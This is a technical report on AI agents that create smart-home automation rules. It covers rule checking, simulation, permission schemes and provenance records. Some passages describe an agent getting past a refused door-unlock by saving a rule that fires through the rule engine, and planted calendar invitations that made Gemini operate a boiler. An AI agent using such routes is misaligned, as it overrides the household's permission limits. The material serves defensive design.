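A discount factor that works well for a forecast made in January can therefore give almost no weight to the same damage in a forecast made in October. A factor very close to 1 solves this, but the forecast then has to cover months of weather and household activity.

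*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, also warns that the window must be long enough to include delayed impacts. It considers an alternative in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the window instead of a single action. Harm after the window ends would still go unnoticed.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner and colleagues' method by adjusting the strength of the penalty based on experience, and obtains guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is harder in a household, where experience comes slowly. The heating rule might run for three months before its first undesirable outcome, which could be a burst pipe.

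### Searching every state a set of rules can reach

Model checking can test a rule for later effects without predicting what will happen on a particular date, if it can examine every situation that its model allows. The software represents the home as a set of states with transitions between them and searches for a path to a state that violates a stated requirement, called a property. If such a path exists, the software returns it as a counterexample.

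Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018) built Soteria, a checker of this kind for apps on Samsung's SmartThings platform. They mention turning off the heat in winter as one of the dangers of home automation. Soteria analyzes an app's source code to find which device states the app can produce and which events lead from one to another. For example, an app with a leak sensor and a water valve has four states, because the sensor is either wet or dry and the valve is either open or closed. A thermostat could have far too many states to search, so Soteria groups together temperatures that the app treats the same way.

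Soteria combines the models of several apps to check them together. In one example, a fire app opens a valve to supply the sprinklers, and a leak app closes it when its sensor detects the sprinkler water. Each app passes when checked alone, but together they cut off the sprinklers' water while the fire is still burning.

The Soteria analysis tool checked 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps violated at least one, all from the user community and none from Samsung's reviewed collection. Three of the 28 groups of apps also contained violations. On a separate set of 17 deliberately faulty apps, Soteria found 17 of the 20 planted violations and gave one false warning. Two of the three it missed, a data leak and a case of changing permissions, were outside what it was designed to analyze.

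*A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (2022) describes two other tools that use similar methods: IoTSAN, which uses a different model checker, and iRuler, which also models how information flows between rules.

Yu and colleagues' TAPFixer tool models more physics and timing. It includes nine physical channels, such as temperature, humidity and smoke, as well as the timers, slow changes and late sensor reports described earlier. Where a value is uncertain, such as how long a fire burns, the tool uses a range of values.

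Yu and colleagues compared TAPFixer with four other tools on 21 test cases. TAPFixer found the violations in all of them. Soteria missed all nine that depended on physical channels, delays or uncertain durations. The best competitor, TAPInspector, missed only one case, which the researchers had written themselves to test for uncertainty. These results are therefore good evidence that physical modeling helps, but weaker evidence about how TAPFixer would perform on unfamiliar rules.

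TAPFixer can also propose repairs. In one set of tests, it fixed 4,544 of 5,244 violations (about 87 percent), taking about three seconds per patch. When 23 people reviewed a sample of its results, most agreed with the patches. The few who still disagreed after an explanation wanted limits on how long a rule stays in force, such as only during summer. TAPFixer doesn't support such limits, although a seasonal one would have made the heating rule much safer.

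### The property somebody has to write

A model checker finds only violations of the properties on its list. Two possible properties for the heating example are

G(nobody home → heater off)

G(indoor temperature ≥ 5 °C)

where G means "at every moment". The first is on TAPFixer's list of 53. The heating rule satisfies it apart from the two-hour wait, so a checker with only this property would object to the delay and not to the missing temperature limit.

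TAPFixer generates a very similar rule itself. Its repair for the heater and window described earlier adds a rule that turns the heater off when the user leaves. That makes sense if the danger is a heater running unattended, but in January it could leave the empty house dangerously cold.

If the household adds the second property, the two can conflict, since on a cold enough day no rule can satisfy both. TAPFixer handles such conflicts by ranking properties. For example, it ranks opening the windows when there is carbon monoxide above closing them when it rains. A household could likewise rank frost protection above saving energy, but only if someone has already thought of the risk of frost.

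The model also has to include freezing temperatures. To keep the search manageable, TAPFixer limits each quantity to a range around the values in the rules. In Yu and colleagues' example, the rules contain 16, 20 and 24 °C, so the model covers 15 to 25 °C. Temperatures outside that range do not change what those rules do, but freezing temperatures do affect the pipes. The heating rule contains no temperature, so it would not extend the range to include freezing.

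### Language models as writers and checkers

Language models can now write the rules, check them, or do both. *AutoIoT* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes automation rules, with instructions to avoid conflicts, and then translates them into code for Maude, a formal verification program. Maude checks for contradictory commands, opposing effects and chains of rules, like those described earlier. The verification is exact, but if the language model mistranslates a rule, Maude verifies the wrong one.

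In *SHACR*, Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026) use a language model to check rules. They took 203 rules from public collections and platform documentation and distributed them across 70 apartments in a simulated building. Eighty-eight of the rules were involved in a conflict.

SHACR gives the model a knowledge graph that records which devices in the home affect what. In one apartment, one rule runs a robot vacuum every day, another treats movement in the hallway as a sign that someone is home, and a third unlocks the front door during the day when someone is home. When the vacuum drives through the hallway, the door unlocks. The rules don't mention that a vacuum can set off a motion sensor, but the graph includes that link.

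The table compares SHACR with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, given only the rules. It also includes IoTC², an older formal method that Marghalani and colleagues reimplemented for the comparison.

| Checker | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | Harmless rules flagged (of 115) |
|---|---|---|
| IoTC² | 38 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rules only | 42 | 14 |
| SHACR | 70 | 20 |
| SHACR with seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

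The results in the last row are probably too good, because Marghalani and colleagues chose some of the examples to match the false alarms in their own test set. They say the perfect precision is likely optimistic for real homes. The model dates from May 2025, and newer ones may infer more from the rules alone.

Conflicts that arise through a shared quantity such as temperature were the hardest to find. Without worked examples, SHACR detected 16 of 31 of these conflicts, compared with 34 of 38 direct contradictions. The misses were concentrated in apartments with long chains of effects, a pattern the researchers attribute mainly to incomplete modeling of the environment.

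SHACR might detect the earlier problem where the heating rule disables a frost rule, because one rule's action changes a state that the other depends on. But if the heating rule is the only rule in the house, there is no conflict for a checker to detect.

### The cost of false alarms

Some harmless pairs of rules look like conflicts. Marghalani and colleagues give the example of a grow light that turns on below 200 lux and off above 800 lux. The commands are opposites, but they can never be triggered at the same time. In another pair, one rule locks the door when everyone is away and the other unlocks it if there is smoke. The second rule is supposed to override the first.

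SHACR without worked examples flagged 17 percent of the harmless rules. In the test set, 78 percent of its warnings were still correct, partly because 43 percent of the rules were in conflict. If only 5 percent of the rules in ordinary homes were in conflict, SHACR would correctly flag about 40 out of 1,000 rules and wrongly flag about 165, so only one warning in five would be right. Users who see that many false alarms may start approving everything.

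A checker can correctly predict what a rule will do and still flag behavior that the user wants. Celik and colleagues asked SmartThings users about the apps that Soteria had flagged. One app sounds an alarm when a flood sensor detects no water, and a user explained that this was a reminder to water the trees at Christmas. Another turns lights on and off in an empty house, which a user said could make the house look occupied. A counterexample helps because the user can see exactly what would happen and decide whether it is a problem.

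Penalties for side effects can also cause false alarms. Lindner and colleagues note that in chaotic environments, where small differences grow quickly, almost any action leads to a very different future. A strong penalty then discourages the agent from acting at all, while a weak one may fail to prevent real damage.

### Rehearsing a rule in a simulator

An agent could also test a rule in a simulated home before saving it in the real one. Seo and colleagues propose using their SimuHome simulator, which can jump ahead in time, in this way. The agent would run its plan in the simulator, revise it if something went wrong, and only then save it. Further simulations at regular intervals could catch problems that appear after the rule is in place.

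The researchers did not test this proposal, so its success rate is unknown. In their other experiments, GPT-4.1 found few of its own failures when it inspected the home, so a rehearsal would probably work best if separate software checked the simulated home against clear limits, such as a minimum temperature.

SimuHome would need changes before it could reveal the January problem. At each step of Δt seconds, it adds the effects of the heaters and coolers to the room temperature T and then moves the result towards a baseline b:

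T_new = T + αΔt(b − T)

With no device running, this is a step-by-step version of the cooling formula, where α is one divided by the time constant in seconds. The constants are adjustable, so setting b to −10 °C and α to about 0.000007 per second, instead of the default 0.0002, would reproduce the unheated house in the example. Seo and colleagues describe how a simulated window could bring in the outdoor temperature. The simulator would also need residents who come and go, and rules that respond to them.

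A model checker searches all the sequences of events its model allows, but a rehearsal follows one at a time, so the choice of scenarios to rehearse matters as much as the physics. If the agent rehearses the heating rule with the current weather and a normal working day, the house gets slightly cool. To find the fault, the agent has to rehearse severe cold together with an absence of at least two days.

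Lindner and colleagues recommend similar tests for people who design an agent's rewards. Their example is a trading system, which designers can run on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme ones. A home agent could replay the coldest week of the past 20 years with the family away, then repeat it with a guest whose phone is not registered. This also reduces the horizon problem, because the test can start on the January evening when the rule fires and skip the preceding three months.

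### Changes after the check

Even a correct forecast applies only to the home as it was at the time. Suppose that in October the agent saves the heating rule together with a working frost rule, and a model checker approves the pair. In November, another resident adds a rule that turns off all smart plugs at night, including the one that powers the hallway temperature sensor. The frost rule then receives no readings at night, so the October approval no longer applies.

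Checking the rules again after every change would help. The evidence on speed is fairly encouraging for small sets of rules. TAPFixer took an average of 162 seconds to check and repair groups of 21. Marghalani and colleagues suggest that SHACR could save time in large buildings by analyzing only the rules that have changed since the last scan, though it would still have to compare each changed rule with all the old ones. The apartments in their study had about three rules each, so the results are weak evidence about a home with 70.

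A home can also change without a new rule, such as when the family moves the camera to a different plug, buys a robot vacuum or installs firmware that alters how the thermostat regulates heat. Someone has to update the model of the home after each change, or the checker will use an outdated one. Residents can also add rules through the manufacturer's app without involving the agent. A check at the rule engine would cover any of these rules stored there, but a check in the agent's session would miss them.

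## Should permission to control a device include permission to program it?

Forecasts and checks will miss some bad rules, so a household may also want to limit which agents can save rules. If controlling a device and programming it required separate permissions, an agent could be allowed to switch the heating off when somebody asks but not to save a rule that keeps switching it off. This applies the principle of least privilege, described in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, that a program should have only the rights it needs for its job.

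### What a rule adds to a command

He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, compare two things a babysitter might do with a smart lock: unlock the front door from inside the house, which carries little risk, or set a lasting rule that unlocks it whenever anyone rings the bell. The rule is far riskier, although the lock receives the same command in both cases.

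Suppose an agent may send the commands in a set C, and its session runs from t₀ to t₁. Permission to control devices then covers

{(c, t) : c ∈ C and t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁}

Permission to save rules covers

{(c, t) : c ∈ R and t ≥ t₀}

where R is the set of commands that the rule engine can send. The second set has no end time, because a rule normally runs until somebody disables or deletes it. If the family in the heating example is out for more than two hours every weekday, the rule sends about 65 "off" commands between mid-October and mid-January, all from one tool call.

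When people ask an agent to switch off the heating immediately, they know roughly how cold it is and who is at home. They can't be sure of either when they approve a rule that will send the same command on future days. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that delayed operations in general can outlast the approvals behind them.

A rule engine usually controls the whole home, so an agent that is allowed to save rules might reach devices that it has no permission to control directly.

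### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that agents bring this old problem back because the person who makes a request, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the action can all be separate.

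In a home, the rule engine can be the deputy. Suppose an agent may switch the hallway light and save rules, but may not unlock the front door. It saves the rule "when the hallway light turns on, unlock the front door" and then turns on the light. The agent is allowed to make both tool calls, and the door opens because the rule engine has permission to unlock it.

No AI agent is known to have done this in a real home, but one could do it without bad intentions. In Seo and colleagues' simulated home, GPT-4.1 often recovered from an invalid command by trying something else. If an agent's command to unlock the door for a courier is refused, it might try to unlock the door with a rule instead.

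The agent can also be a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues treat planted instructions, such as the calendar invitations that made Gemini operate a boiler, as a case in which an agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. If the agent can save rules, a stranger's text could pass through two deputies, and the resulting rule would remain after the user deleted the invitation.

Whether the trick with the light works depends on whose permissions the platform checks when the rule fires. Sample code in Home Assistant's developer documentation checks a user's permissions only if the call carries a user ID, and otherwise performs the action without a check. A rule that fires at eight in the evening isn't triggered by a user, so its call may arrive without an ID.

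SmartThings does at least some permission checking when a client saves a rule. In *Token access tier not sufficient for some of the devices used*, forum user 7kcajoeb describes trying to create a rule with a Nest thermostat in its condition and getting an error that the token lacked sufficient access. SmartThings accepted the same rule with a different device. However, the saved rule may not belong to the program that created it. In a SmartThings community *Tutorial* on controlling a color-changing light, the platform's reply lists the home's location as the rule's owner.

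One remedy is attenuation, which means that authority must narrow each time someone passes it on. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, require this for agents that delegate tasks to other agents. Applied to a home, it would mean

rights(rule) ⊆ rights(agent) ⊆ rights(user)

The platform would then refuse the rule that unlocks the door, because the agent is not allowed to unlock it directly. The platform could check this when the agent saves the rule, each time the rule fires, or both.

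### Matter

The Matter standard for smart home devices has four main privileges. The definitions in the table come from the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *ACL Cluster* (2021), a machine-readable part of the standard. The thermostat examples are illustrations.

| Privilege | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's data | Read the room temperature |
| Operate | Performing the device's main function | Turn up the heating |
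| Manage | Changing the device's "persistent configuration" | Change a stored link to another device |
| Administer | Reading and changing the device's access list | Give another controller access |

Matter's Operate and Manage privileges roughly correspond to controlling and programming a device. Each entry in a device's access list names a privilege, the controllers that have it, and the parts of the device it covers. An agent with its own identity could therefore have Operate on the lights and only View on the lock. The entries have no field for the time of day or a person's approval, so Matter alone can't support a condition such as "only if the owner agrees".

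In practice, the line between controlling a device and programming it is less firm. According to the Matter SDK's *access control guide*, the Operate privilege is enough by default to write attributes, which are a device's data values, although particular functions can require more. Some of these values persist, so an agent with Operate could set a low target temperature that stays in place all winter, unless the thermostat requires a higher privilege.

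Hubs leave a bigger gap. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *studying Matter*, the controller that first sets up a device has Administer on it by default. In many homes that controller is the hub. An agent that works through the hub uses the hub's identity, so the thermostat cannot distinguish the agent's commands from others sent through the hub. A rule stored on the hub also doesn't change the thermostat's configuration. When the heating rule fires, the thermostat receives an ordinary command from a controller with full rights. Withholding Manage from the agent would protect the thermostat's settings but would not stop the rule.

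### SmartThings

SmartThings has separate permissions for controlling devices and programming them. An app asks the user for scopes, which are named permissions attached to the token that identifies the app. SmartThings' *API Access App Setup* lists x:devices for sending commands to devices and w:rules for writing rules. (The w stands for "write", but w:devices only allows an app to rename or delete devices.) An agent with x:devices and r:rules could switch the lights and explain the existing automations, but not add new ones.

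The w:rules scope doesn't distinguish between a rule that dims a lamp and one that unlocks a door. The scope table doesn't show whether an app also needs x:devices to save a rule that sends commands. The error the forum user received suggests that SmartThings checks access to the devices in a rule, but a single refusal doesn't show how complete the check is.

An agent can also trigger rules without permission to write them. The x:locations scope lets an app change the home's mode, for example from "home" to "away", and SmartThings' *Rules* allows rules to depend on the mode. If a household already has a rule that turns off the heating in "away" mode, an agent can turn off the heating by switching the mode to "away".

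The table has no scope for firmware. If a device accepts "install the update" as an ordinary command, x:devices would presumably cover that command.

The harm a misplaced permission could do also depends on how long access lasts and whether users can see the resulting rules. According to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*, a personal access token now lasts 24 hours, but one created before 30 December 2024 can last up to 50 years. A forum answer in *When I create rules through REST API, I can’t see this automation* explains that rules created through the programming interface appear only in a separate web app, not in the mobile app. A family that uses only the mobile app could have an agent's rule for months without seeing it.

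### Home Assistant

Home Assistant attaches rights to user accounts. Mintlify, a documentation site that quotes the program's source code, describes separate rights to read, control and edit. Administrators have all three, while ordinary users can read and control every device. An access token carries the rights of the account that created it, so an owner can restrict an agent by giving it an ordinary account. That account could still unlock the front door, because the built-in user policy gives the same rights over locks as over lamps.

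The restrictions on these accounts were incomplete at first. Home Assistant's *user permissions* (2019), which introduced the two groups, described the feature as "unfinished". The interface hid the configuration menus from ordinary users, but the developers had not yet verified that every programming interface checked permissions. Hiding menus does not stop an agent, because it uses the programming interface directly. The post describes the software in March 2019 and is not evidence that the gap still exists.

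The newer interface for AI apps groups its tools into sets, and Home Assistant notes that some work only for administrators. The "Device control" set works only on devices that the owner has exposed to it. Another set can perform any action, so a single permission covers both switching on a lamp and installing firmware. An owner who turns that set off comes close to separating permission to control a device from permission to program it.

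The unofficial add-on is designed to allow programming. Glama, a directory of such tools, describes it as a server for configuring Home Assistant, with tools that restart the system and manage backups. Users who choose which server to install are therefore also choosing which permissions to grant. SmartHomeScene warns that people easily confuse the add-on with the two official integrations.

Some device makers separate these permissions more clearly. Nuki's *Scopes* lists one permission for operating a smart lock, another for changing its configuration and a third for managing who may use it. An agent with only the first could open the door for a visitor but not give them lasting access. However, a rule engine with the same permission could still open the door every day at noon.

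### What people want

Weijia He and colleagues asked 425 adults in the United States, all paid online workers, to imagine that they owned a smart home. Each participant considered one of 22 capabilities, meaning a particular action on a particular device, and decided whether each of six people, from a spouse to a neighbor, should have it always, sometimes or never. Only about 19 participants judged each capability, so the percentages for any one capability are rough.

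Participants in the study by He and colleagues were much more restrictive about software updates than about lights. The researchers grouped installing updates with adding users and connecting new devices. About 90 percent of participants would always allow a spouse to do these things and 40 percent would always allow a teenage child, but fewer than 20 percent would always allow anyone else. Participants were most permissive about lights, and the researchers suggest letting anyone at home adjust them by default.

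The findings on rules mostly concern what happens when a system gets a permission wrong. Of the participants who would never let a neighbor write rules for the lock, 92.9 percent said it would be a major inconvenience if the system allowed it by mistake. For a young child writing rules for a robotic lawn mower, the figure was 70.6 percent. These percentages exclude participants who would allow it at least sometimes, so they overstate overall concern.

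Mistaken refusals bother people too. Participants who would always let a person write rules for the lock rated a mistaken refusal a major inconvenience in 58.8 percent of their answers. Many feared that a malfunction would lock someone out.

The study supports separate permissions only indirectly. The researchers report no statistical test of whether people treat switching a light differently from writing rules for it, and they asked about family and visitors, not AI agents. Some conditions participants wanted would also need adapting for agents. For permission to write light rules, 68.4 percent of participants thought a person's location should matter, but an agent has no location in the home, so a platform would have to use the location of whoever the agent is acting for.

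### An example policy

Cedar is an open-source language for writing access policies. *Childproofing the Control Plane* (Windley, 2026) proposes using it to limit what OpenClaw, an AI agent, can do through Home Assistant. Before each tool call, software between the agent and its tools checks the request against the policies. Each request consists of a principal (the agent), an action, a resource (the device) and a context, such as the time or whether anyone is home. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy overrides every "permit" policy.

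Windley's example Cedar policies allow changes to lights and heating but forbid unlocking doors. One policy, meant to prevent lasting configuration changes, forbids disabling an automation but doesn't mention creating one. Cedar would still refuse a request to create one, because it denies anything that no policy permits, but adding a broad permission for automations would allow it.

The policy below adapts Windley's approach. It allows light commands, requires approval for each new rule, and blocks firmware updates.

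```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"home_agent",
  action in [Action::"light.turn_on",
             Action::"light.turn_off"],
  resource in Entity::"lights"
);

permit (
  principal == Agent::"home_agent",
  action == Action::"automation.create",
  resource == Entity::"rule_engine"
)
when {
  context has approved_hash &&
  context.approved_hash == context.rule_hash
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"home_agent",
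  action == Action::"update.install",
  resource
);
```

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. The second policy therefore permits only the exact rule the user approved. The checking software has to supply both codes itself, or the agent could approve its own rules.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Turn on the hallway light | Allowed |
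| Save the heating rule without approval | Refused |
| Save the heating rule after the user approves it | Allowed |
| Change "two hours" to "one hour" after approval, then save | Refused, because the codes differ |
| Install a thermostat update | Refused |
| Switch the heating off now | Refused, because no policy permits it |

With the user's approval, this agent can save a rule that switches the heating off, although it can't send that command itself. If the approval is supposed to lend the agent the user's authority for that one rule, this is fine. A household that wants strict attenuation could add a condition to the second policy:

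```
["light.turn_on", "light.turn_off"]
  .containsAll(context.rule_actions)
```

The agent could then save a rule only if it already had permission to send every command in it. The checking software would have to list every action the rule could cause, including indirect ones, such as those of another rule triggered by a mode change.

The policy's terms also have to match what the tools really do. If the agent uses a tool that can perform any action, and the checking software looks only at the tool's name, it can't tell a firmware update from a light command. Zhou and Zhang express the general requirement as

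α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives all the effects those credentials and checks allow, α describes the effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general. The credential is valid, and nothing in it prevents the agent from emailing Bob.

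The same thing could happen on SmartThings if approving one heating rule gave the agent a token with the w:rules scope, since the platform might then accept other rules from the agent. The checking software should therefore keep the token and submit the approved rule itself.

Windley describes the OpenClaw setup as conceptual and had not yet connected the parts, so there are no results on how well it works. A drawback of the policy is that if the agent can't install updates, the household depends on the manufacturer or a person to install security fixes.

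### Objections and replies

The effects of a one-shot command can last as long as those of a rule. If an agent turns on a heater and nobody turns it off, the heater keeps running, whatever permission the agent used. Turning the heater off solves the problem if a command started it, but a rule will turn it on again at the next trigger. Still, the form of an instruction is a poor guide to how long its effects last. It would make more sense for a platform to treat a permanent thermostat hold like a rule, and a hold that ends at the next programmed period like a command.

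An agent with permission only to control devices can still imitate a schedule if it keeps running. For example, it could check every few minutes whether anyone is home and send "off" to the thermostat once the home has been empty for two hours. SmartThings directs developers who want to run automation logic on their own computers to a different service. Withholding permission to save rules would not prevent this kind of automation, but the agent would have to send each "off" command itself. A monitor on the agent's tool calls could then check each command against January's weather, and the commands would stop if the agent lost its access.

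This arrangement is also less reliable. If the agent's computer crashes after sending "off", nothing sends "on" when the family returns, whereas a rule engine on the hub would still send it. A strict ban on rules could lead developers to choose the less reliable design.

Approval prompts tire people, and earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that smartphone users did not always pay attention to them. That is a reason to ask about rules but not every command. A household that gives 30 commands a day and adds two rules a month would see about 11,000 prompts a year if the agent asked every time, but 24 if it asked only about rules. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, which for the heating rule would have to include the season.

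They also recommend that a prompt explain what additional access it would give. For the heating rule, the explanation might read "This can switch the heating off at any time of year, with no minimum temperature". The user might notice the problem more easily in that sentence than in the rule itself.

Finally, an automation is often exactly what the user wants. "Don't heat the house when nobody is there" is a request for something lasting, and an agent that could only send single commands would be little help. Separate permissions leave room for such requests, provided that the agent can ask for more authority when it needs it. Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent first look for a plan π that satisfies

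π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal g with at least the required quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set the agent already has. If every plan in Π_q(g) needs a permission outside G, the agent can ask for a specific extra permission, propose a more modest result or ask the user what they meant.

Many thermostats have an "away" setting that lowers the target temperature, to 12 °C for instance, without switching the heating off. If the agent in the example already had permission to use that setting, it could have met the October request without writing a rule. This would have required less authority. It would also have protected the pipes, though only because the thermostat's designers had thought about frost.

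## How can people tell later which rules an AI agent made?

A household that lets an agent save rules may need to find those rules months later. Someone who comes home to a cold house in January has to work out which rule switched the heating off, then who asked for it, who approved it and what it was for. Some platforms now help people find the rule fairly well, but they do much less to answer the other questions, which is why nothing connected the hub's log entry in January to the agent's session in October.

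A provenance tag would fill that gap. It is attached to a rule or setting and records who or what made it, when, and at whose request. The three existing systems described below record the origins of automated actions in general, and their designers did not have AI agents in mind.

### What the tag should contain

Suppose the user in the heating example is called Maria. A complete tag for her rule might look like this:

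| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Away heating", version 1, hash 9c41e7 |
| Agent and model | Home agent 2.1, model release 2026-09 |
| Session | No. 7f3a, 14 October 2026, 19:02 to 19:06 |
| Person | Maria, owner |
| Request | "Don't heat the house when nobody is there" |
| Approval | Maria tapped "Save" for hash 9c41e7 |
| Time saved | 14 October 2026, 19:05 |
| Purpose | Save energy while the house is empty |
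| Replaced | No earlier rule; thermostat was on "heat" at 20 °C |

Knowing which model release wrote a rule is useful because models make characteristic mistakes. GPT-4.1, for example, often fails to notice contradictory times. An owner who learns of such a weakness could look up every rule that model wrote.

The approval field has to show whether someone approved this particular rule or only gave a general permission. If Maria had told her AI app to always allow the tool that saves automations, the entry should read "none for this rule", with the date she gave the general permission.

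*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, defines provenance as the source, the timestamp and the transformation that produced a stored item. For the heating rule, the transformation turned Maria's sentence into "off after two hours" and left out a temperature limit. With the request and the rule side by side, Maria could see in January that nobody had discussed a limit.

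### Building controllers

BACnet is a standard protocol for building automation. Several sources can send commands to the same valve or fan, so the controller keeps the commands in 16 numbered slots, and slot 1 has the highest priority. If P_i is the command in slot i and S_i is its source, the controller uses

value = P_j, source = S_j

where j is the lowest-numbered slot that holds a command. If every slot is empty, the controller falls back on a default value and the source becomes "None". ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that maintains the standard, quotes this rule in an official interpretation. The controller also keeps the time of each command.

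An operator might set a fan to full speed in slot 8 while a schedule has a command in slot 16. The source field identifies the operator's workstation until somebody clears slot 8, and then it identifies the schedule. A building manager can therefore spot a forgotten override and see how long it has been there.

The field can hold only a device, an object inside a device, or a network address. An agent that worked through a gateway would probably appear as the gateway. If the agent stored a schedule in the controller, the field would presumably identify the schedule but not the agent that created it.

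The entry is also weak proof, because the standard lets the source device supply the entry itself for values without priority slots. According to *command.valueSource*, a manual page from the industrial control software maker Elipse, the company's BACnet driver can both read and write the source field of one type of object.

### Home Assistant's context identifiers

Home Assistant attaches a context to events and changes of state. The context has three fields: its own identifier, the user who started the change, and the parent, meaning the context that caused this one. When the heating rule fires in January, the records would look roughly like this:

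| Step | Context | Parent | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last phone leaves | A | none | none |
| Two hours later, "Away heating" starts | B | A | none |
| The thermostat changes to "off" | B | A | none |

If Maria had switched the heating off in the app, the last column would show her user ID. An automation gets a new context without a user. According to Home Assistant, this is meant to separate the automation's actions from the privileges of whoever triggered it.

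Before September 2026, owners had to guess which automation had caused a change and then search through its trace. Now they can select an entry in the activity log to see what started the change, which automations or scripts it passed through, and the change itself (Frenck, 2026, *2026.9*). Maria could get from the cold radiator to "Away heating" with one tap. The log explains why the automation ran, but none of the three context fields listed in Home Assistant's *State and state object* identifies who wrote it.

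The chain can also break earlier, because some triggers do not create a context. In the forum thread *Context.parent_id*, a user found the parent field filled in when a state change triggered an automation but empty when a repeating time pattern did. A user in *Using context* had the same problem with a scheduling extension. In *Setting a boolean based on context.user_id*, the user field was empty although someone had turned on a fan through an Amazon Echo, so an empty user field doesn't prove that an automation acted.

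Dates could help match a rule to an agent's session, but they have also been unreliable. Home Assistant added "created" and "modified" columns in August 2024. Users in the thread *WTH* reported that the columns showed wrong dates for some automations, and that one automation edited minutes earlier had no date. These are individual complaints, and later releases may have fixed the problems.

### ProvThings

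Wang, Hassan and colleagues found in *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (2018) that the logs of several home platforms listed events without connecting them. A log might show movement at 11:13 and a light turning on at 11:14, but not whether the movement triggered the light. Their research system, ProvThings, records these connections.

ProvThings inserts lines into the source code of automation apps and of the programs that represent each device on Samsung's SmartThings platform. It follows only the paths that lead to sensitive actions, such as unlocking a door or sending a message, and the sensitive data that those actions use, because recording every instruction would produce too much data. The inserted lines send records to a server, which joins them into a graph of data, actions, and the apps or devices responsible. An investigator can use the graph to trace an action back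 to its causes, or a cause forward to its other effects.

One of the researchers' examples has a delay much like the one in the heating example. A malicious app that is supposed to lock the door when everyone leaves fetches the command "unlock" from an attacker's website and stores it. In the example graph, the app stores the command on 1 April and the door unlocks on 1 May. The graph shows the path from the unlocking back through the stored command to the website.

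To test ProvThings' accuracy, the researchers built apps for 26 known or plausible attacks. Two researchers independently worked out from the code what each graph should contain, then settled their differences. ProvThings recorded every expected node and link in all 26 cases, including one with 173 nodes. However, the researchers had written the attack apps themselves, and they did not test whether ordinary owners could use the graphs, leaving that to later user studies.

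The cost was moderate:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra delay, 236 apps in a simulator | 20.6 percent on average (75 milliseconds) |
| Extra delay, two apps with physical devices | 5.3 and 4.5 percent |
| Storage for a busy home with 500 events a day | About 260 kilobytes a day |
| Time to trace a sensitive action in a graph of 2 million nodes | 9 milliseconds on average |

At that rate, a year of records takes up less than 100 megabytes, so storage is no reason to delete October's records before January.

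A similar tool could probably trace the "off" command in January to the heating rule, and the rule to the message that created it. It couldn't trace further back, because the agent's conversation with Maria took place outside the platform. If the message included the session number, an investigator could continue the trace in the agent's log. The method also relies on the platform and the devices to send accurate messages, since a compromised device can send false ones that make the graph wrong.

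Such a detailed history of a home is itself sensitive. The researchers recommend that platforms let customers choose how much detail to record, how long to keep it and who may see it.

### How tags get lost

**Somebody edits the rule.** In November, Maria changes "two hours" to "one hour". The tag still names the agent, but the rule is now partly hers. If the tag contains a hash, the platform can detect that the text has changed, but not who changed it. To record that, it needs a new entry for each version. Home Assistant users can get a similar record by keeping their configuration files in Git, a program that tracks versions of text. In *New "created_at" & "modified_at" properties*, one user points to Git's "blame" command, which shows who last edited each line and when.

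**Somebody copies or exports the rule.** If the platform stores tags in a separate database, a neighbor who receives the text of Maria's rule doesn't get its tag. If the tag is part of the text, the neighbor gets it too, but it is misleading because Maria never approved anything for the neighbor's house. When a rule is imported, the platform should keep the old tag as history and start a new one.

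An automation can lead an agent to write a new rule on a day when nobody made a request. For example, an automation might run the agent every Sunday to tidy up the home's rules, and the agent might add one. The new rule's tag should point to the Sunday automation, and that automation's tag should point to the person who set it up. Without those links, the new rule appears to have no source.

**The agent uses the owner's account.** HA-MCP, the unofficial Home Assistant add-on, needs access to an administrator's account. If it uses a token from the owner's own account, "the server's changes show under your name", according to its documentation. The safer option described there is a separate account for the add-on, which improves the record but doesn't limit the agent, because that account still has full administrator rights. In one of the add-on's sign-in modes, all users share the same Home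 Assistant credentials, so the record might show that the agent acted but not whether Maria or her teenage son had asked it to.

The problem also occurs outside homes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, warns that agents often act "indistinguishably from users". It calls for agents to have their own identities and act explicitly on a person's behalf.

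A thermostat may store "off" or a permanent hold without recording where the setting came from. Similarly, a firmware version number doesn't show who started the installation. The hub can record the source instead, but replacing the hub may then erase the only record of where a setting came from while the setting is still in force.

### Signed records and permissions

The simplest tag is a label or a line in the rule's description, such as "made by AI". This helps with honest mistakes, but it is poor evidence in a dispute because anyone who can edit the rule, including the agent, can also change or remove the tag.

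A signed record is harder to alter. When the agent submits a rule, the platform computes

s = Sign_k(hash(rule), tag)

where k is a secret key that the agent cannot access. As with signed firmware, the check fails if anything has changed, in this case either the rule or the tag.

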